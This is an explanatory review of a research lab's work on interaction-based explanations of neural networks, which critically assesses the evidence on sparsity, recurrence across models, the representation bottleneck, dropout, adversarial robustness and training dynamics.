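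The theory does not give a value for η. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the language samples and 86.9% of the images. For each choice of n, C and ε, they also drew 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that meet the two criteria, and reported the 95th percentile of M. This was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and 108.5 in another. One in twenty of the sequences has a higher M, and random sequences may not resemble those of trained networks.

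For ten variables the limit is loose. If the full output is scaled to 1, M must be at least about 1, because the effects add up to the output. With the 2% tolerance from the experiments and the average η for language models, U is at least about 130. With M at 7.8, U is about 1,040, roughly half of the 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. The measured counts are much lower than that, so for inputs of this size the experiments are better evidence of sparsity than the theorem is.

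### How well a few interactions fit

Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. They also tested language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and PointNet, a network for 3D point clouds, on 100 motorbikes. Each input had nine or ten variables. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not vary much with model size.

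The team then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and predicted the output on every masked sample. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit is this close partly because of the method. There are twice as many possible effects as outputs to match, and the optimizer picks the combination with the smallest total effect, which tends to be sparse. But 100 effects would not come close to fitting 1,024 unrelated numbers, so the network's output must also change in a fairly regular way as parts of the input are masked.

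The R² also doesn't show how much the groups contribute, because single variables count as interactions of order 1, and ten of those alone might fit most of the outputs.

### Do the same interactions recur?

Li and Zhang themselves raised the main doubt, that interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation", in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* They reasoned that if a network has really learned a pattern, it should use that pattern on other inputs of the same category, other networks trained for the task should learn it too, and the pattern should consistently push the output in one direction.

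For the first test, they collected the interactions that were most often salient across a category. A dictionary of 30 to 100 of these usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in each input. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a dictionary of 100. It covered 83.0% of the salient interactions for a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in CelebA face photographs, and 68.7% for PointNet on motorbikes from ShapeNet. Both tests used nine variables that people had labelled, such as the nose or the front wheel.

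A random dictionary of that size would hold only about a tenth of the possible interactions, so the overlap is well above chance. But networks tend to have stronger low-order interactions, and nine variables have only nine single effects and 36 pairs. A dictionary of 100 could hold them all, even if AND and OR versions count separately, for a total of 90. A general preference for small groups would therefore produce considerable overlap even if the network had learned no particular pattern. The researchers also scored each dictionary on the inputs they had used to build it.

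In the second test, 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network, with the highest overlap among the strongest interactions. For random sets of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5%. The random sets came from all possible interactions, most of which are middle-order, so this comparison does not control for the low-order advantage either.

For the third test, Li and Zhang checked how often an interaction's effect had the same sign across the inputs where it was salient. The average was usually above 80%, compared with 50% for an even split.

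Their experiment with corrupted labels is more convincing. They trained five-layer networks to locate a device indoors from wireless signal strengths, and gave a growing share of the training samples random labels. As the share rose, the dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions, and the effects became less consistent in sign. Adding random noise to the inputs had the same results. The interactions still added up exactly to the output in every case, so the tests of recurrence detect something about training that universal matching can't. But the evidence comes from one small dataset, and repeating the experiment on a large language model would be useful.

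They also made a dataset with an easy shortcut, in which all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red. Networks trained on it had much weaker interactions between image patches than networks trained on the original photographs. Colour alone was enough for the task, so this is the expected result if interactions reflect how a network solves it.

Ren and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for recurrence. They write that if every input had its own set of interactions, the network would contain an explosively large number of patterns. This makes recurrence plausible but doesn't prove it, since large networks might well store a great many patterns.

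### Interactions shared by language models

The lab's 2024 work on generalizable interaction primitives introduced a way to extract interactions that several networks share. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues looked for such interactions in Qwen, LLaMA and several other models, using financial texts and Wikipedia articles. They count an interaction as shared by two models if it is salient in both and has the same sign.

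Each prompt gave about 50 to 150 interactions. The shared ones were mostly of low order, meaning they involved few words, and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. The others involved more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues also found that more advanced models shared more interactions, and suggest that these models may be converging on common inference patterns.

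Zhang and colleagues found the same preference for low orders when they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They drew no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where interactions are very rare.

Part of this agreement follows from the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues chose target words that both models already ranked first, so both models' scores usually have to rise as the prompt is filled in, which by itself favours shared positive effects. Language models also learn from overlapping text. Two models could both give weight to the combination of "strong" and "spatial" because the words often appear together, even if they process the pair quite differently internally.

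### From a sparse fit to what a network encodes

The lab disputes the charge that interactions are mere arithmetic. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) argues that if a few concepts explain an output, they are more likely to reflect essential knowledge than "a mathematical trick without clear meanings". Together with the corrupted-label experiment, this is a fair reason to take interactions seriously as a description of the network's behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that the network itself uses them.

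One problem is that the fit covers little of the network's behaviour. The interactions involve only about ten variables, chosen in advance, and only one of the 1,024 samples they have to match is the original input. The rest are unusual inputs with parts missing, so a pattern that appears across them could partly reflect how the network reacts to the missing parts.

Another problem is that the proofs apply to any system with suitable average outputs, so they cannot show how a particular system produces them. Ren and colleagues stress that sparsity comes from the task, not the architecture, and Zhang and colleagues expect it in other black-box systems too, since they never refer to a network's layers or weights in their proof. Two networks with the same outputs on all the masked samples would have the same interactions by this method, even if one had memorized a table and the other had computed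 each answer.

The lab's papers differ on whether interactions are the patterns a network actually uses. In June 2026, Lou and colleagues wrote that evidence and theory "guarantee" that interactions can be regarded as a language model's primitive inference patterns. In August, Zhang and colleagues conceded that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network does, and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". They describe their method as projecting the network's real inference patterns onto the space of interactions. Zhang is the last author of the June paper and the first author of the August one. The August wording fits the evidence better, because a projection can be accurate and useful without showing the parts the network uses to build its answer.

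### Use by other researchers

Li and Zhang's tests appeared at ICML in 2023 and the first proof at ICLR in 2024. Both are among the main machine learning conferences. The most substantial outside evidence comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that wanted faster ways to compute interactions.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, calculated every Harsanyi interaction for three models with about 20 variables per input. Two were language models, one for judging film reviews and one for answering multiple-choice questions. The third was a set of decision trees for diagnosing breast cancer. In all three, a few thousand of the roughly one million interactions were enough for a near-perfect fit. This supports the lab's finding of sparsity on inputs with twice as many variables, and shows that sparsity also occurs in models other than neural networks.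 But a small share of the interactions can still be far too many for a person to read.

The group then stopped using Harsanyi interactions for its search algorithm. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier algorithm failed in practice because it amplified noise. An interaction of order 5 adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if each output has a small independent error, the variance of the combined error is 32 times as large as for a single output. Ren and colleagues had listed the same effect among the cases where sparsity fails. SPEX uses Fourier coefficients instead. Each coefficient also belongs to a set of variables, but its contribution changes sign whenever one of those variables is masked or restored. Each is computed by averaging over all the outputs, which reduces random errors.

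SPEX can handle inputs with about 1,000 variables, and on long inputs it reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. So accounting for groups of words improves the fit, at least on tasks that require a model to combine information. Kang and colleagues cite the lab's work as evidence for sparsity, and their criticism concerns computation. They don't take a position on whether interactions are symbols a network has learned.

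Their change of method nevertheless bears on that question. Describing an AND of five words takes one Harsanyi interaction but 32 Fourier coefficients, while describing an odd-or-even rule over five variables takes one Fourier coefficient but 31 Harsanyi interactions. Yet both descriptions are sparse for real language models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that about 200 Fourier coefficients matched the accuracy of their full description in a film-review task and an image-captioning task. A sparse fit therefore can't settle which units a network uses, because researchers can get one with either kind of unit.

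Butler and colleagues also found that when a set of variables had one of the strongest Fourier coefficients, so did more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one of its variables. AND effects would produce this pattern, since the 32 coefficients for five words include one for every smaller group of those words, but other functions could too. They cite the first proof as showing that transformers, the networks behind current language models, have sparse Fourier spectra. That claim is stronger than Ren and colleagues' result, which was about Harsanyi interactions and depended on their conditions and on limited cancellation.

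Stan and colleagues' review also cites the lab's paper on sparse concepts, along with its papers on decision trees and quaternion networks. A citation in a broad review shows that researchers in symbolic explanation know of the work, but gives little evidence of whether they accept the theory.

### Whole networks and their parts

Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, arguing that interactions belong to the entire network and cannot be attributed to particular neurons. They also say that interactions, unlike individual neurons, transfer between samples and between models, and suggest that interactions may therefore be more fundamental.

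Interactions are easier to compare across models than neurons are, because researchers define interactions by the input. Two language models that read the same sentence have the same input variables, so a researcher can immediately check whether both respond to "green hand". Neuron 500 in one model has no natural counterpart in the other, so a researcher first has to find out which neurons correspond, if any do. Being easier to compare doesn't make interactions more basic to the computation.

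Butler and colleagues propose using interactions between inputs to find which combinations matter, then using mechanistic work to investigate how the model computes with them. They also applied their method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components that move information between words. They switched off different combinations of heads, measured accuracy on history questions, and used the resulting interactions to decide which heads to remove. The reduced models were more accurate than those pruned by scoring each head separately. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

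## What the lab explains with interactions

The lab has used interactions to try to answer long-standing questions about deep learning, such as why tiny changes to an image can fool a network, and when a network starts to overfit, or learn quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. It has also tried to explain beauty. *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks* (2021) proposes that aesthetic images make a network strengthen salient concepts and discard inessential ones, though the researchers say the idea needs more verification.

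Most of these explanations depend on the "order" of an interaction, and the lab has used that word in two ways. From 2020 to 2022 it mainly studied pairs of variables. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the variables in S are present. The extra effect of having i and j together, in a context S of other variables, is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The average of Δ over all contexts of exactly m variables is I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), the pair's interaction at context order m.

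This average mixes Harsanyi interactions of many sizes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, derive a formula that amounts to

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = Σ_{q=0}^{m} C(m, q) · A_q(i, j),

where A_q is the average Harsanyi interaction of all sets made up of i, j and q other variables, and C(m, q) is the number of ways to choose q variables from m. Context order m therefore covers sets of 2 to m + 2 variables.

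If a ten-word sentence has no interactions except the invented effect of 1.7 for "green hand", the interaction between those two words is 1.7 at every context order from 0 to 8. If the only interaction is instead a joint effect of 1.2 for "take it easy", the interaction between "take" and "it" is 0 at order 0, 0.6 at order 4 and 1.2 at order 8, because larger contexts are more likely to include "easy". So "high order" in the early papers means that most of the input was visible during the measurement, while in the later papers it means that many variables have to act together.

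### The representation bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, compared the strength of pairwise interactions at different context orders. They divided each image into 256 patches and averaged the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over 50 images and 200 pairs of nearby patches per image. Interactions were strong when less than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were present, and weak when about half were. The same U-shaped curve appeared in several image classifiers and in small networks trained on tabular data. Deng and colleagues call this a representation bottleneck and conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions of intermediate complexity. They contrast this with people, who they believe learn most from an image when about half of it is visible, but they measured only the networks.

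*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same curve in vision transformers, 3D point cloud networks and language models such as BERT. The curve was already present after about ten passes through the training data. Deng had moved to Xi'an Jiaotong University by then, but Zhang Quanshi was a senior author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

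Their explanation concerns gradients, which tell the training program how to adjust each weight. Deng and colleagues split every adjustment into parts, one for each pair and context order. The part for order m is an average over C(n − 2, m) contexts. With 12 variables there is one context at order 0, there are 252 at order 5, and there is one again at order 10. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out in a large average, so the middle orders receive a weak training signal. The proof assumes that the gradients average to zero and are independent across contexts. The strength of learning is then proportional to

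F⁽ᵐ⁾ = (n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) × 1/√C(n − 2, m).

For 12 variables, the signal at order 5 is about 3% of the signal at order 0. For 256 patches, the formula makes the middle orders more than 10^37 times weaker than order 0, far too weak to match real networks. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a smaller number, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant. The curves then match well, but this adds an adjustable number to the theory. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since two contexts that each contain half of an image usually share many patches.

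More seriously, the same cancellation affects the measurement itself. Suppose a network's score on every masked sample were a random number. With 12 variables, the average at order 5 would combine 252 unrelated values, and its typical size would be about 16 times smaller than at either end. Random scores would therefore produce a U-shaped curve too. The dip may mean only that a pair's effect varies with its context, not that the network has failed to learn anything about the pair. Each strong interaction at the upper end also adds little to the output, because one at the highest context order has a weight n − 1 times smaller than one at order 0 when the pairwise interactions are summed.

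Deng and colleagues' attempt to change the curve says more about what networks can learn. They compare the score on a set of visible patches with the score on a smaller set inside it:

v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the image that are visible. This difference depends most on interactions with context orders near r₁n, and not at all on those above r₂n. One additional training loss rewards the network for classifying images correctly from the difference, and another rewards it for making the difference uninformative. The losses strengthened or weakened the intended orders. AlexNet networks pushed towards the middle orders reached 86.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 88.52% with ordinary training, and for VGG-16 the figures were 90.29% and 90.50%. Networks can therefore use middle-order interactions at little cost when the training calls for them.

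The losses also changed other behaviour. The first two columns of figures in the table are for VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The last column is for a five-layer network that predicts income from census data, tested on adversarial inputs.

| Training favours | Training loss | Test loss minus training loss | Accuracy on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| low context orders | 0.226 | 1.75 | 42.40% |
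| no particular order | 0.006 | 2.98 | 38.22% |
| high context orders | 0.011 | 3.35 | 7.31% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order networks generalize better and high-order networks fit their training data better. The low-order networks did have a smaller gap between training and test loss, partly because they fitted the training data less well. Their test accuracy was similar to that of the other networks and not consistently higher. Among the image classifiers, high-order networks didn't fit the training data better than ordinary ones in any of the four comparisons.

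High-order networks depended more on the overall structure of an image. They lost much more accuracy when patches were missing at random than when patches were missing only near the edge. But both loss functions also train the network on masked images, so the experiments change more than the order of interactions.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each training step. Zhang and colleagues explain its benefit through interactions between the units of one layer, instead of between parts of the input. If dropout removes half of the units, a pattern that needs five particular units is complete in one step out of 32 on average, so the network has few chances to learn it. Their proof that dropout weakens interactions overall also assumes that most of these patterns' effects have the same sign. Otherwise, removing some effects could leave a larger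 total, because effects of opposite sign cancel each other.

The lab tested whether interactions are linked to overfitting by giving 5% of the training samples wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. Interactions were 12% stronger in the mislabelled samples than in the others on Tiny-ImageNet, 68% stronger on handwritten digits and 81% stronger on face photographs. This is a correlation, but the lab also trained networks with a loss that directly penalizes interactions. On a small part of CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.0% with this loss and to 67.5% with dropout. BERT's accuracy at judging film reviews rose from 76.3% to 78.0% with the loss and to 77.1% with dropout.

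Suppressing interactions can therefore help a network that has little training data, but this doesn't establish that dropout works the same way. In VGG-11, switching off half the units reduced interactions by 14%, and accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.9%. Switching off 90% reduced interactions by 71%, and accuracy fell to 28.5%. The direct penalty removed more than 99% of the interaction strength, yet accuracy rose to 63.9%. Dropout must also affect the network in some other way, and interaction strength alone can't predict accuracy.

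### Adversarial robustness and transferability

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, propose that perturbations, the small changes that make an input adversarial, mainly disrupt interactions at high context orders. In ResNet-18, perturbations lowered the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059 when 95% of the image served as context, but changed it only a little when less than half did.

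Some of this difference follows from the way they measure interactions. Masking a patch also removes the perturbation in that patch, so a context with 5% of the image contains about 5% of the perturbation, while a context with 95% contains nearly all of it. Ren and colleagues make a similar point in their theoretical argument, which they describe as a partial proof. They argue that high-order interactions are affected more because their contexts contain more of the perturbation. Since the measurement makes this result likely, it is weak evidence that complicated patterns are the fragile part of a network.

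Ren and colleagues also studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed examples and becomes harder to fool. For each pair of patches, they divided the absolute value of the average effect by the average of the absolute effects. The ratio is 1 if the pair always pushes the output in the same direction, and close to 0 if its effects cancel out across contexts. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low context orders. Ren and colleagues infer that these networks learn small patterns that belong clearly to one category. If the parts of a peacock count only towards "peacock", they are hard to combine into evidence for a bicycle. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on local shapes rather than the outline of a whole object.

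Ren and colleagues removed random pixels from adversarial images and filled the gaps with the average of the surrounding pixels. With 30% of the pixels removed, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 44.14% of the images correctly again. Masking a single square that covered about a quarter of the image restored only 7.12%. They attribute the recovery to the loss of high-order interactions. But removing and smoothing pixels also destroys much of the perturbation, which would help whether or not interactions were involved.

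Deng and colleagues provide a better test because they trained different networks to favour particular context orders. The low-order network was far more accurate than the high-order one on adversarial versions of the census data, but the difference was much smaller on data about television commercials (29.76% against 22.00%). These results make it more plausible that relying on high context orders contributes to fragility, at least in small networks trained on tabular data.

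A perturbation made to fool one network sometimes fools another, which researchers call transferability. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) studied interactions between the parts of a perturbation rather than the parts of an image. They proposed that when the parts depend strongly on one another, the perturbation fits the original network too closely to work on a different one. Across pairs of ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers, perturbations with stronger internal interactions transferred less well. They also report that penalizing these interactions improved transfer. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, although a penalty can also change other properties of a perturbation.

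In the abstract of their paper, they say they "discover and prove" the negative correlation. The follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), acknowledges that the earlier version had not proved it and offers a proof. It also extends the explanation from five existing methods to twelve, and shows that all twelve can reduce interactions within a perturbation. It concludes only that weaker interactions "may to some extent" be a common reason why these methods work.

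### How interactions change during training

The lab's later work on training uses AND and OR interactions, so order now means the number of variables in the set. Ren and colleagues followed these interactions in image classifiers, BERT and a network for 3D point clouds. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 3% as large as the average difference between the scores for full and fully masked inputs.

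Before training, when the weights are random, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders. Most of the possible sets of variables are also of medium size. For example, ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrink towards zero and low-order ones grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of higher and higher order. These are changes in relative strength, because the researchers rescale the interactions at each stage to correct for the network's outputs growing overall.

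The second phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen, the usual sign of overfitting. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* interprets the first phase as the removal of noise and the second as a gradual move from underfitting to overfitting. In a follow-up, Ren and colleagues derive the two phases mathematically and report that the theory predicts the measured curves well. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the growth of complex interactions causes the gap to widen. A stronger test would prevent complex interactions from growing in the second phase and check whether the gap still widened.

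The two meanings of "order" can explain why the two phases seem to contradict the representation bottleneck. Deng and colleagues found strong "high-order" interactions even early in training, but by this they meant pairwise interactions measured when nearly the whole image is visible. A network that has learned only pairs and triples of patches can still have strong interactions of this kind, because the measurement includes all the smaller effects.

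### Do complex interactions generalize?

The link between complexity and overfitting depends on whether complex interactions are less useful on new data. This is difficult to test because interactions are computed from a network's outputs, so a set of test images has none of its own for comparison. In their paper on the emergence of symbolic patterns, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second network to provide the comparison. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and trained a VGG-16 on each half. An interaction in the first network counts as generalizable if it is also salient in the second, with the same sign. The reasoning is that a pattern learned from two separate sets of images is probably not a quirk of one set.

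By this measure, more than 70% of the total effect of first-order interactions was generalizable, compared with only 32.75% for sixth-order interactions. The share was 42.7% for positive interactions and 31.6% for negative ones. After eight of the 256 passes through the training data, most of the interaction strength was at orders 1 and 2. Medium- and high-order interactions grew stronger as the network overfitted.

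The large difference between the orders fits the lab's account. However, low orders have an advantage here, as in the tests of recurrence, because there are so few possible sets that two networks will often share some by chance. Comparing the figures with the overlap expected by chance at each order would show how much of the difference reflects generalization. The two networks also have the same architecture, so they may share patterns that have nothing to do with the images. But two networks could also learn different patterns that both work well on new images, and the test would count those patterns as failures.

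A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution over values instead of one fixed number. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove that mean-field variational networks, a common type of Bayesian network, are less likely than standard networks to encode complex interactions, and their experiments support this. The result fits with the dropout work, since Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown in 2016 that dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Ren and colleagues add that avoiding complex interactions doesn't necessarily make a network weak, because such interactions generalize poorly and adversarial perturbations easily disrupt them.
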